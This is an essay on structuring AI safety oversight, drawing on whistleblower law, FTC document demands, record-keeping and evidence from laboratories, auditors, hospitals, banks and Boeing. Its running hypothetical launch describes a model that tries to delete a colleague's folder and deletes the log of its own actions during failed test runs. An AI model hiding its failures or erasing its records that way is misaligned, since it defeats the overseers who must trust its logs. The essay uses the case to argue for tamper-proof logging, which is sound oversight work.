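In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish. The AI Act also brings such reports under the EU's general whistleblower law, and it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for that protection. The whistleblower law covers contractors and, in some circumstances, relatives who might suffer retaliation. Covering relatives matters because, as the Institute for Law and AI notes, both members of a couple often work in the industry.

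Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no expert body at home would hear them. European officials could investigate a model sold in the EU, but they could probably do much less for an engineer whose Californian employer fired her under a Californian contract.

There is still no federal law in the United States written for AI whistleblowers, although Congress has several proposals:

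- The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, went to a committee. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no further action by June 2026.
- That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass.
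- The Great American AI Act, a draft from the House of Representatives, has its own whistleblower protections. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch compared the three proposals in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), published in August when all three were still proposals. They prefer Grassley's approach because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring 50 possible victims. The version in the defence bill also covers contractors. They would like Congress to go further but think most of the provisions are right, including a ban on contracts that force employees to settle disputes in private arbitration.

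A federal law could also take protection away. The House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws too. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Californian employees could end up with stronger or weaker rights than they have now, depending on the final wording.

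### What companies promise

Companies' own policies matter most to staff whom the law doesn't protect. Some employees distrust those policies because of OpenAI's record. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

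OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. It offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month let staff report breaches of it anonymously, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. SB 53 now requires large developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish their internal policies.

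When a company publishes its policy, outsiders and prospective employees can compare its promises with its conduct. But a promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce when managers can give another reason for dismissing somebody.

### Companies with more internal reports

Executives may worry that an easy reporting channel will produce a flood of complaints and lawsuits. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary American companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other firms. It compares how heavily employees of listed companies used these systems with the lawsuits and government fines that followed.

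An increase of one standard deviation in a company's use of its internal reporting system, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 per cent less in settlements over the next three years. Managers may have heard about problems early enough to fix them. A large number of reports may therefore be a sign that staff trust the system, and a board that receives no reports should find out why.

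The study can't establish that the reports caused the improvement. Stubben and Welch controlled for differences between companies, but good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits in other ways. In addition, most reports to such hotlines concern personnel matters, such as harassment or discrimination. An employee who can describe a manager's behaviour may find it harder to explain why three odd runs in 400 are alarming, and whoever takes the report may find it harder to judge.

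### Records that nobody writes

All these rights could discourage people from keeping records. If reviewers, regulators and courts can demand whatever the engineer writes down, her manager may ask her not to write it, which would leave the safety team with good access to records that contain much less.

Research on data breaches shows that companies often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators after a breach, in the hope that opponents in court will never see the findings. They do this because American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, under attorney-client privilege. A related rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

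In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited the investigators' contact with the company's staff and restricted who could read the investigators' conclusions. Some lawyers discouraged written reports. The company's own security team could then learn less about how the attackers got in, which made it harder to prevent the next breach.

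Court decisions encouraged this caution. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The ruling gave lawyers who wanted to protect later reports from disclosure a reason to make them less useful to the business.

The interviews show that these practices exist and why lawyers adopt them, but not how many later breaches the practices caused. The interviews also concern investigations after an attack, when everybody expects a lawsuit. An engineer running a routine test a week before launch may not be thinking about lawyers.

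Some companies have also limited what employees put in writing and how long records are kept. In 2024, the judge in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business found that the company had for years deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default and had taught employees to avoid certain competition-law terms in writing. The case was about competition rather than safety, but Google also builds some of the most capable AI models, so at least one AI company has discouraged written evidence when it feared legal trouble.

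### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

AI companies now have a more immediate reason to think about who might read their safety documents. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the news. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's source, whose account appears in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The demands covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies.

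Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Then, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Nobody has published evidence that these demands have changed what AI companies write down. Any effect can only be inferred from cases like the ones above, and it could go in either direction.

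The demands might make staff more guarded. An engineer who wrote in a chat that "the model hides its failures" might now worry that an FTC lawyer would read that sentence without seeing the 100 clean runs that followed. The company's lawyers might ask her to call them first, or take over the investigation and limit what the safety team could see. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If those included outside evaluators, companies might hesitate to share candid material with them.

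But keeping concerns out of writing has legal risks too. A company that has received a legal demand for documents can't lawfully destroy the ones it covers. Investigators can also question people under oath, so they may still learn of a doubt that an engineer never wrote down. And SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. To rely on that exception, a company would need records of what it had tested and why it believed the results.

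### Automatic logs and duties to record

Supporters of access rights reply that the most important records needn't depend on anyone being willing to write them. The test system can log every run, including the three bad ones, before the engineer or a lawyer has seen the results. Lawyers would also find it hard to claim privilege over a log that the company keeps for ordinary engineering reasons.

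Investigators can't use logs that have already been deleted. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anybody investigated an incident. The finding recommends keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. In the invented launch, the model tried to delete a colleague's folder a month ago, so a 30-day limit might already have erased the details. The model also deleted the log of its own actions in the three bad runs, so the company would need to store a second copy that neither the model nor the product team could change.

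The law does little to make AI companies keep records of their tests. If a developer redacts part of a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule doesn't cover ordinary test logs. A company could set its own rule that every launch file must list all the tests the product team ran, any failures and the reasons for dismissing them. The safety team could compare the list with the automatic logs, and a missing entry would be evidence that something was wrong. Such a rule could discourage the product team from running extra tests, as Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests, so the safety team would still need to run or require some of its own.

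The engineer's doubt about the standard tests is the hardest thing to record, because a duty to write down every worry would probably lead engineers to write either nothing or pages of defensive boilerplate. She could instead mention her doubt in conversation, and the safety team could design a harder test whose results the system would log automatically. The company would then have a record of the danger without recording her opinion, but she would have to trust the safety team enough to start the conversation.

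## Do people tell enforcers less?

The case for a purely advisory safety team assumes that product staff would tell an enforcer less than they would tell an adviser. A clean test of this would give a safety team the power to penalise and change nothing else, but research in other fields only approximates such a test. For example, the fall in Danish aviation reports followed a change in who could read them, not in the regulator's powers. The most detailed evidence comes from university laboratories, where two safety offices with the same powers had very different relationships with the same scientists.

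### Two safety offices in the same laboratories

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared the two offices at a large American research university. The biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological material, and the health physicists oversaw radioactive material. Both offices reviewed scientists' plans, helped them get a licence to use the material, trained them and inspected their laboratories. Their staff had similar qualifications. Huising based her comparison on the 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, where the same scientists had to satisfy both offices.

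She spent four months shadowing the two groups five days a week and helped them collect waste and inspect laboratories. She then returned for several days a month over 22 months, carried out 61 interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations.

The biosafety officers kept the expert work for themselves and left waste collection, spills and equipment checks to contractors and the laboratories. They visited mainly for annual inspections and training, and preferred to deal with the professors in charge. The health physicists did everything themselves. Two or three times a month they came unannounced to collect waste, deliver supplies and test the floors and sinks for contamination. Huising calls these menial jobs "scut work" and says scientists would probably have been surprised to learn that the person lying under a bench to check a sink had a doctorate in nuclear medicine.

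The health physicists came to know how each laboratory really worked, including who had slept through the training and who would never care about the rules. One of them, with 40 years' experience, visited a laboratory more often when people there looked tense, because they might be close to publishing and that was when they made mistakes. When a demanding professor had to move into a smaller space, the health physicists lent him their own laboratory and moved his refrigerators for him. In return, he told them things about his department and others that one health physicist called "invaluable". This is the study's clearest case of somebody disclosing more to a reviewer who had helped him, but it is a single anecdote.

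The biosafety officers knew the science from research plans and published papers, which leave out most of what happens in the laboratory. When a student asked how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, an officer gave the wrong answer. Contractors sometimes found biological waste outside laboratories that had never produced any, which is how a junior officer had discovered several new users of dangerous organisms. A senior colleague saw no point in looking for users this way, since laboratories were supposed to register. A safety team that relied on product teams to fill in its launch forms would also be assuming that people report what they are supposed to.

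For decades none of this had any visible consequences. Then, after a government inspection in 1999, the university hired managers to standardise its safety work, who set up ways for scientists to complain to them. Scientists raised 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, of which 11 reached the managers. They raised seven about the health physicists, who settled all of them inside the laboratories.

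The managers made the biosafety officers write down their procedures and gave academic departments much of the oversight. They also asked the health physicists to take over the disposal of biological needles and broken glass. Both offices had told scientists to keep laboratory doors closed, which the scientists hated. The university kept the health physicists' rule but dropped the biosafety officers' rule once the officers admitted that no regulation required it.

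### Presence and leniency

The health physicists also enforced rules, and did so far more often than the biosafety officers, so the comparison doesn't show that friendly advisers learn more than inspectors. When one health physicist found a contaminated needle in the ordinary rubbish, he listened to the researcher's complaints about the training, arranged for the whole laboratory to take it again and told her to sort out the bag herself. Another found the doors open, sympathised with the scientists, insisted that they close the doors and said with a grin that he was watching. He kept looking in for the next two days. The health physicists also learned which researchers they had to threaten and which they could simply tease in front of colleagues.

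Both offices had formal authority, but they differed in how often they visited, how much practical help they gave and whether they corrected people privately. Being present regularly may therefore matter more than being lenient. In the hypothetical launch, a safety team with a veto might still hear about the deleted logs if its members were often around and had a record of helping engineers find the causes of such problems.

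The study can't establish this, because the two ways of working weren't assigned at random. The offices' founders had chosen them decades earlier, and the offices may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities they attracted. The health physicists could also detect radioactive contamination with a Geiger counter, so some of what they knew didn't depend on people telling them. And the managers were looking for reasons to standardise the work, so complaints had greater consequences than they normally would have.

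Complaints are also a poor measure of disclosure. Huising did not count how many mistakes scientists admitted to each office, and the university's records showed no earlier difference in accidents or failures. A complaint to a manager can be useful information, since it may show that a rule is confusing or unnecessary. The health physicists' way of working kept that information inside the laboratory. One of them called it an advantage that "there is no record" when you fix a problem on the spot.

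An AI company should worry if its engineers tell only a safety adviser about problems. If an adviser quietly helped three product teams with models that deleted their logs, the executives might never learn that the company had a general problem. The company could ask advisers to record each problem they find without naming the person who caused it, though some engineers would probably become a little more guarded.

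### Laboratory heads who ignored inspectors

Patience and practical help may not work on the most powerful people. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, examined 5,057 safety violations that inspectors recorded in 236 laboratories between 2006 and 2010, and drew on 105 interviews with safety staff. Like Huising, they studied a large research university in the eastern United States with a safety coordinator in each department. It may be the same university, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

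Inspectors found an average of 6.6 violations per laboratory per year, ranging from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste. Laboratories with more research money had more violations, even after Basbug and colleagues allowed for how many people worked there and how many papers they published. In their main model, doubling a laboratory's funding was associated with only about half a violation more per year. But a laboratory had 5.6 more violations in years when its funding was in the university's top 5 per cent than in years when its funding was below the median. Professors with permanent posts also seemed to have more violations than those without, but this difference disappeared once the model included funding.

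According to the safety staff, some laboratory heads denied that the rules mattered, some disputed the inspectors' findings and some left the matter to a student or technician. One professor who had received the same findings for several years said he "didn't think they were important". When a laboratory kept failing, the university sent a third letter threatening to close it and inform the government agencies that paid for its research. Laboratories always responded to that letter, although Basbug and colleagues found no case in which the university had closed a laboratory over safety.

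This study measures violations, not disclosure, and its account of the professors comes from the people whose advice they ignored. Well-funded laboratories may also do riskier or more complicated work than the controls capture. Still, the inspectors usually knew about the problems because they had gone to look. They lacked influence over the person in charge, and a credible threat worked after several rounds of explanation had failed. The interviews don't show whether professors told the inspectors less after receiving a letter with such a threat.

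Sometimes nobody follows up on a safety inspection. Basbug and colleagues begin with Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who died after a chemical fire in December 2008. She was not wearing a lab coat. Two months earlier, inspectors had told the professor in charge that people in the laboratory were working without lab coats. Nobody corrected the problem, and the safety office did not come back to check.

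An AI company's equivalent of the well-funded professor might be the head of its most profitable product, who could ignore an adviser more safely than a junior manager could. But some powerful professors could still be reached. One department head had repeatedly skipped his online safety training, so a coordinator enforced the requirement by sitting beside him for two hours while he completed it. He argued with the text and ended up suggesting better ways to handle biological waste, which the online form would not have collected.

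### Insiders, outsiders and serious problems

Huising and Basbug et al. observed real workplaces, where many things vary at once. An experiment can hold most of those things constant, but participants say what they would do instead of being observed doing it. Burt (2014), in *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, ran such an experiment with 85 American office workers who had dealt with auditors. He recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

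The participants imagined that they worked for a company and that an auditor was about to interview them about its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Thirty-eight expected an internal auditor, who worked in the same building and whom the company paid in much the same way as it paid them. The other 47 expected an external auditor from a firm across town. Everybody read about the same four weaknesses in the controls, two serious and two minor, and learned that the auditor didn't know they had this information. They then rated how likely they were to tell the auditor about each one, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

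| Weakness | Severity | Internal auditor | External auditor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff keep passwords to confidential customer data on notes under their keyboards | High | 5.39 | 4.02 | 1.37 |
| Sales staff change contracts without permission | High | 5.73 | 5.00 | 0.73 |
| Sales staff don't record discounts | Low | 4.36 | 4.21 | 0.15 |
| Nobody records who attended company meals | Low | 4.97 | 4.70 | 0.27 |

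People were more willing to talk to the internal auditor, but the difference was clear only for the serious weaknesses. Burt reports a p-value of 0.001 for those and 0.25 for the minor ones. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

Burt reports a p-value of 0.012 for all four weaknesses together, but this looks too low. The calculation appears to count each participant twice, since it has 168 degrees of freedom and only 85 people took part. It also counts only differences in the direction Burt predicted. Counting each person once and including differences in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.07, based on the averages and spreads in the thesis. With the same corrections, the p-value for serious weaknesses is still below 0.03, even on the least favourable assumption about how a person's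 two answers were related.

In the disclosure model of company boards, people have the most reason to withhold the facts that would most change a reviewer's decision. Burt's participants, however, were more willing to tell the internal auditor about serious weaknesses than minor ones, with average ratings of 5.56 and 4.67. Many explained that they would speak up to protect the company. With the external auditor, the averages were almost the same, at 4.51 and 4.46. In that case, people who wanted to protect the company tended to think they should keep quiet, because the information would reflect badly on their employer.

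Burt also asked participants directly why they might hold something back. Fear of repercussions and a wish not to hurt the company both scored a little over 4 out of 7 with the internal auditor and nearly 5 with the external one. When Burt included both motives in one statistical model, only the wish to protect the company predicted how much people would share. But all four weaknesses were other people's failures, and an engineer who had herself given a model access to the wrong folder would have much more to fear.

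Burt's experiment tested whether people confide more in an internal auditor than in an external one when both are checking up on them. It doesn't compare an enforcer with an adviser, because both auditors were carrying out the same legally required assessment and the internal auditor reported to a committee of the board. The participants were also taking no risk, because XYZ did not exist and nobody could lose a bonus over their answers.

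If the result holds in AI companies, it is mildly encouraging for an internal safety team with a veto, because engineers might still see its members as colleagues. Outside auditors would have more reason to worry. An engineer might tell the safety team about the deleted logs but not tell a visiting auditor, believing both times that she was protecting the company. A later section covers Burt's second experiment, which tested whether internal auditors judge what they hear fairly.

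### Auditors as police

Internal auditors have long worried that colleagues see them as police. The Internal Audit Foundation, which belongs to the professional body that publishes the Three Lines Model, surveyed 6,506 people worldwide for its 2024 report *Internal Audit: Vision 2035*, and 48 per cent thought people regarded internal auditors as the organisation's police.

That figure measures how auditors and others in their field think auditors are seen. It doesn't show what auditors' colleagues think of them or withhold from them. Respondents could also choose several descriptions. Chambers (2025), in *Internal auditors must take ownership of how we're perceived*, notes that two in five said their organisations saw them as "trusted advisors". Some auditors may well have both reputations, as the health physicists did. The profession is trying to move towards advice. The Foundation's respondents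 expected advisory work to grow from 24 per cent of auditors' time to 41 per cent by 2035.

*An Adversary or an Ally?* (Grzesiak, 2023), a Polish study, collected written accounts from 1,161 internal auditors and 953 people who had been through an internal audit. Most of the people who had been audited had a poor opinion of auditors, and their descriptions included "a corporate policeman", "a spy" and "a snitch". A minority were warmer, and one compared having an internal auditor to having a doctor at hand.

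Only a few of the published accounts address disclosure. One auditor thought employees with an adversarial attitude "may be less likely to report suspicious activities". Grzesiak also cites earlier research in which some employees withheld information from auditors or tried to manipulate their reports, but Grzesiak's own study did not measure how often this happens. Respondents came through LinkedIn and many people refused to take part, so the sample may contain unusually many people with strong feelings about auditors.

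Employees' opinions of auditors depended heavily on the individual auditor. One employee had admired a trainee auditor who worked hard to solve problems, but came to dislike the whole profession when the trainee's successor seemed interested only in finding fault. The two auditors presumably had much the same formal powers. A safety team might likewise lose an engineer's confidence through one unpleasant review, and changing the team's official role afterwards might not restore it.

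A bad image can also make people ignore an auditor's recommendations. Eulerich, Kremin and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Audit Stigma Impairs Internal Audit Outcomes*, surveyed 124 internal auditors in the United States, most of them in the public sector, and 113 heads of internal audit in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Auditors who thought others looked down on their profession reported that colleagues were less likely to follow their suggestions. In the American survey, they also reported more pressure to change or suppress their findings. The same people reported both the stigma and its apparent effects, so unhappy auditors might have given gloomy answers throughout. When asked whether the profession had a bad name, the Americans were neutral on average and the Europeans leaned towards disagreeing.

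To test for cause and effect, Eulerich and colleagues ran an experiment with 65 business students. Some read a made-up press release that listed internal auditing among reputable and growing professions, while others read a version that listed it among stale and declining ones. The students then decided whether a factory should go ahead with a planned maintenance shutdown, and received an internal auditor's report recommending the opposite. Of those who read the flattering version, 71.4 per cent changed their minds, compared with 43.3 per cent of those who read the unflattering one.

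The experiment measures whether people use advice, not whether they share information. The press release also described the stigmatised professions as drab and uninspiring, and did not suggest that they policed anybody. People might follow a feared safety team's instructions but tell it little, which is the opposite of the problem a boring team might have.

### What hospital staff report

Hospitals provide evidence on disclosure itself, because researchers can compare what staff report with patients' records. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, surveyed staff in eight hospital units for a larger project on medication errors. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors, but in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) she reported that the units whose staff rated their nurse managers and working relationships most highly had higher rates of detected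 errors. The rates differed roughly tenfold between units.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The units he found most open tended to have the most detected errors. Nurses in the less open units kept quiet when they could, and described managers who blamed people for mistakes.

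These error rates measure disclosure more directly than Huising's complaints or Burt's ratings, but they also depend on how many errors people made, and investigators found errors by reading patients' charts as well as hearing about them from staff. The study covered only eight units, and some may have had sicker patients or used more drugs. The assistant's observations make Edmondson's explanation more plausible but don't rule out the others.

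The nurse managers in all eight units had authority over their staff. The difference in reporting seems to have come from how they responded when somebody admitted a mistake, which fits Huising's account of the health physicists. Edmondson's study therefore supports the claim that fear of blame reduces reporting, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a reviewer must give up its power if it wants to hear the truth. One important difference from a safety team is that a nurse manager works on the unit and shares responsibility for its patients.

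Fear is only part of why hospitals miss injuries to patients. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had clinicians review the records of a sample of older and disabled patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals which of the injuries they had recorded. The resulting report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that the hospitals had missed about half, often because staff did not consider the event to be harm or because the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and made changes in response to even fewer.

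An earlier report by the same office, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), gives a rough upper limit on the share of missing reports that fear could explain. Reporting systems missed 86 per cent of harmful events. Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't seen about three fifths of all the events as something to report. They said that about another quarter were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Even if fear explained all of that quarter, it would account for less than a third of the missing reports. But the estimate depends on the administrators, who may not have known when their staff were afraid, or may not have wanted to say so.

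If the engineer in the invented launch dismissed the deleted logs as a glitch, she would fall into the larger group, however kind or harsh the safety team was. A list of example problems to report, with "rare failures that went away" near the top, might make her more likely to report the deleted logs than a promise not to punish her would.

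## Does working closely with product teams weaken safety judgement?

A safety team that spends a lot of time with product teams may hear about more problems, as the health physicists did in the university laboratories. It may also start to see those problems as the product teams do. If this closeness spoils its judgement, the advisory position and the idea of embedding safety staff in product teams both lose much of their appeal.

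The earlier formula for stopping a dangerous launch gives a rough idea of how much a safety team's judgement could weaken before working closely with product teams did more harm than good. Suppose a distant safety team hears of 60 per cent of problems and judges 90 per cent of those correctly, while an embedded team hears of 90 per cent. If the teams are otherwise equal, the embedded one does better as long as it correctly judges more than 60 per cent of the problems it hears of. With these invented numbers, closeness could weaken judgement a lot and still be worthwhile.

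### How capture could work

Capture could come from shared identity, career dependence or a reluctance to reopen advice.

People tend to judge their own group more kindly than other groups. A safety specialist who has worked beside a product team for a year may come to think of the launch as partly hers. She could then sincerely believe that three bad runs in 400 were a glitch, even if nobody had pressured her.

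A member of the safety team may see a danger clearly and still understate it if the product lead writes her appraisal or influences her next promotion.

An adviser may also find it hard to retract her advice. Suppose that on Wednesday the engineer in the hypothetical launch asked her whether 100 clean reruns were enough, and she said yes. On Friday she works out that even with a real problem, all 100 reruns would come back clean almost half the time. To raise the alarm, she has to admit her mistake to people who relied on her. An inspector who had given no advice wouldn't have this difficulty.

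A reviewer can end up checking her own work. An aviation engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare engines to pass certain tests and also conduct those tests on behalf of the US regulator, the FAA. He said this would "cross a line that should not be crossed".

These problems would need different remedies. Paying the specialist from another budget would make her less dependent on the product lead, but she would still like her colleagues and remember what she had already told them.

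### Burt's second experiment

Burt's first experiment suggested that employees would tell an internal auditor more than an external one. In a second experiment, Burt tested whether internal auditors judge such information fairly. 83 internal auditors from New York State and Ontario and 34 external auditors from New York and Pennsylvania rated the seriousness of the four weaknesses from the first experiment, from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

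All the internal auditors first listed three reasons why their employer was good to work for. About half then imagined that the weaknesses were in their own company, and the others imagined that they were in an unfamiliar company their employer had just bought. Some had read an extract from the Institute of Internal Auditors' code of ethics and confirmed that they followed it or a similar code, while others had read an unrelated news article. The external auditors rated the weaknesses of an imaginary client, as a baseline.

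The table shows how each group's average rating compares with the average for all 117 auditors, internal and external. A positive number means the group took the weaknesses more seriously than average.

| Internal auditors judging | After reading the code | After reading a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Their own employer | +0.33 (22 people) | −0.27 (21 people) |
| An unfamiliar company | −0.08 (23 people) | +0.03 (17 people) |

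The external auditors' average was −0.01. Without the code, internal auditors were slightly more lenient towards their own employer than towards the unfamiliar company. After reading the code, they were harsher on their employer than on the unfamiliar company, and harsher than the external auditors.

The evidence for leniency is weak. Burt reports a p-value of 0.042, which is above the thesis's threshold of 0.025 for this comparison. The calculation also seems to have the same flaws as the one for the first experiment, and the same corrections give a p-value of about 0.2. The evidence that the reminder affected auditors judging their own employer is much stronger, with a corrected p-value of about 0.006.

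Burt may have missed a real bias because the two groups didn't differ much in their attachment to the company they were judging. On a seven-point scale, people judging their own employer rated their overlap with the company at 4.64, compared with 4.31 for people judging the unfamiliar one. Nobody had worked with the staff responsible for the weaknesses, given them advice or put a job at risk. The experiment therefore tests a mild form of shared identity and leaves out the other two routes to capture.

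Burt cites earlier research with conflicting findings. In one study of company records, internal auditors usually classed weaknesses as less serious than external auditors did, but an experiment by other researchers found no such leniency.

The reminder's effect is encouraging because a company could easily copy it. AI safety staff have no professional code with the standing of the auditors' code, but a company could write its own and ask reviewers to confirm it at each launch review. The effect might wear off with repetition, though, and harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. A code can also improve a reviewer's reputation without improving her work. External auditors who knew that a client's internal auditors followed the code rated their willingness to rely on them at 4.94 out of 7, compared with 3.83 among those who didn't know.

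### Pressure from executives

Real auditors have jobs at risk. *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (FM magazine, 2015) describes a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. Of these, 55 per cent said they had been asked at least once to leave out or change an important finding, 49 per cent had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and 32 per cent had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

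Executives threatened to fire some of these auditors. Others had their budgets or staff cut and took this as a warning. The figures don't show how many gave in, and the survey didn't compare auditors who worked closely with their colleagues to those who didn't. But the pressure came from people with power over the auditors' careers, so it probably had more to do with that power than with friendship.

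Reporting to the board doesn't always solve this. Larry Rittenberg, who wrote the underlying report with Patricia Miller, said the fault sometimes lay with ineffective audit committees, the groups of directors who are supposed to protect auditors. Some auditors settled a dispute by talking to the executive who wanted the change, which was easier if they already knew each other. A safety team that met the head of product only when it wanted to delay a launch would have no such relationship.

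### Risk managers in the 2008 crisis

Banks offer some evidence on whether stronger reviewers improve outcomes. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) studied the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks). They built a Risk Management Index from hand-collected data on how each company organised its risk management, such as how senior its chief risk officer was and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

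Companies that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In a later version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) report that high scorers also had fewer loans in default, better operating performance and better share returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score was followed by a lower risk of extreme losses and by higher returns on assets, so strong risk management doesn't seem to have reduced profits.

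It is harder to tell whether the risk managers caused these results. A cautious bank might give its risk officer a high rank and also avoid dangerous loans, and its choice of loans might explain the results. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies. They also allowed for size, profitability, the chief executive's financial incentives and the possibility that past risk-taking had shaped the risk controls. These methods can't rule out every alternative. For example, a newly cautious board might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year.

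The index measures standing and independence, not how much time risk staff spent with traders. A highly paid risk officer on the executive team may be independent of the traders but very close to the people who approve the traders' plans. The bank research is a reason for an AI company to give its head of safety a senior position, but it provides little evidence about whether sitting among engineers would weaken the safety staff's judgement.

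### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when reviewers work for the company they review. The FAA has to certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees served as authorised representatives and approved parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid and supervised them.

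Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor gave false readings and new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, describes several occasions when representatives knew things that they didn't pass on to the FAA:

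- In 2013, a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result that the pilot considered "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.
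- In 2017, a representative knew that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the fleet.

The 2013 decision looks like capture, because the representative accepted a description that suited Boeing's schedule and costs. In 2016, by contrast, the representative noticed the danger and spoke up, but colleagues explained it away. No rule required anyone to tell the FAA, and it didn't get the information. At least some of these reviewers, then, kept their judgement while working inside the company.

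Of the more than 520 representatives who answered a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They mentioned workload, deadlines and confusion about their dual role. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress that 97 per cent understood how to report pressure, but knowing how to report it helps little if many of them were afraid to do so.

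The House Committee also describes an older system, in which the FAA appointed such reviewers individually and kept in regular contact with them. Under the later system, Boeing appointed them, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's engineers. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that reviewers under the older one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

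This evidence all comes from an investigation of one aircraft after two crashes. The committee didn't compare the 737 MAX with designs that company employees had certified without trouble, so its report can't show how often certification by company employees failed. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

### When distance weakens judgement

The FAA's own engineers, who didn't work for Boeing, also misjudged MCAS. The office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. An FAA-commissioned technical review found that some were new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft was fit to fly.

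In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft. FAA test pilots knew about the change because it affected their test flights, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. Around the same time, the FAA staff responsible for pilot training let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA also didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after that crash.

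Even people at Boeing could tell the regulator was struggling. In February 2016, one representative complained that some Boeing groups gave the FAA great detail about their plans and others none. The representative had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".
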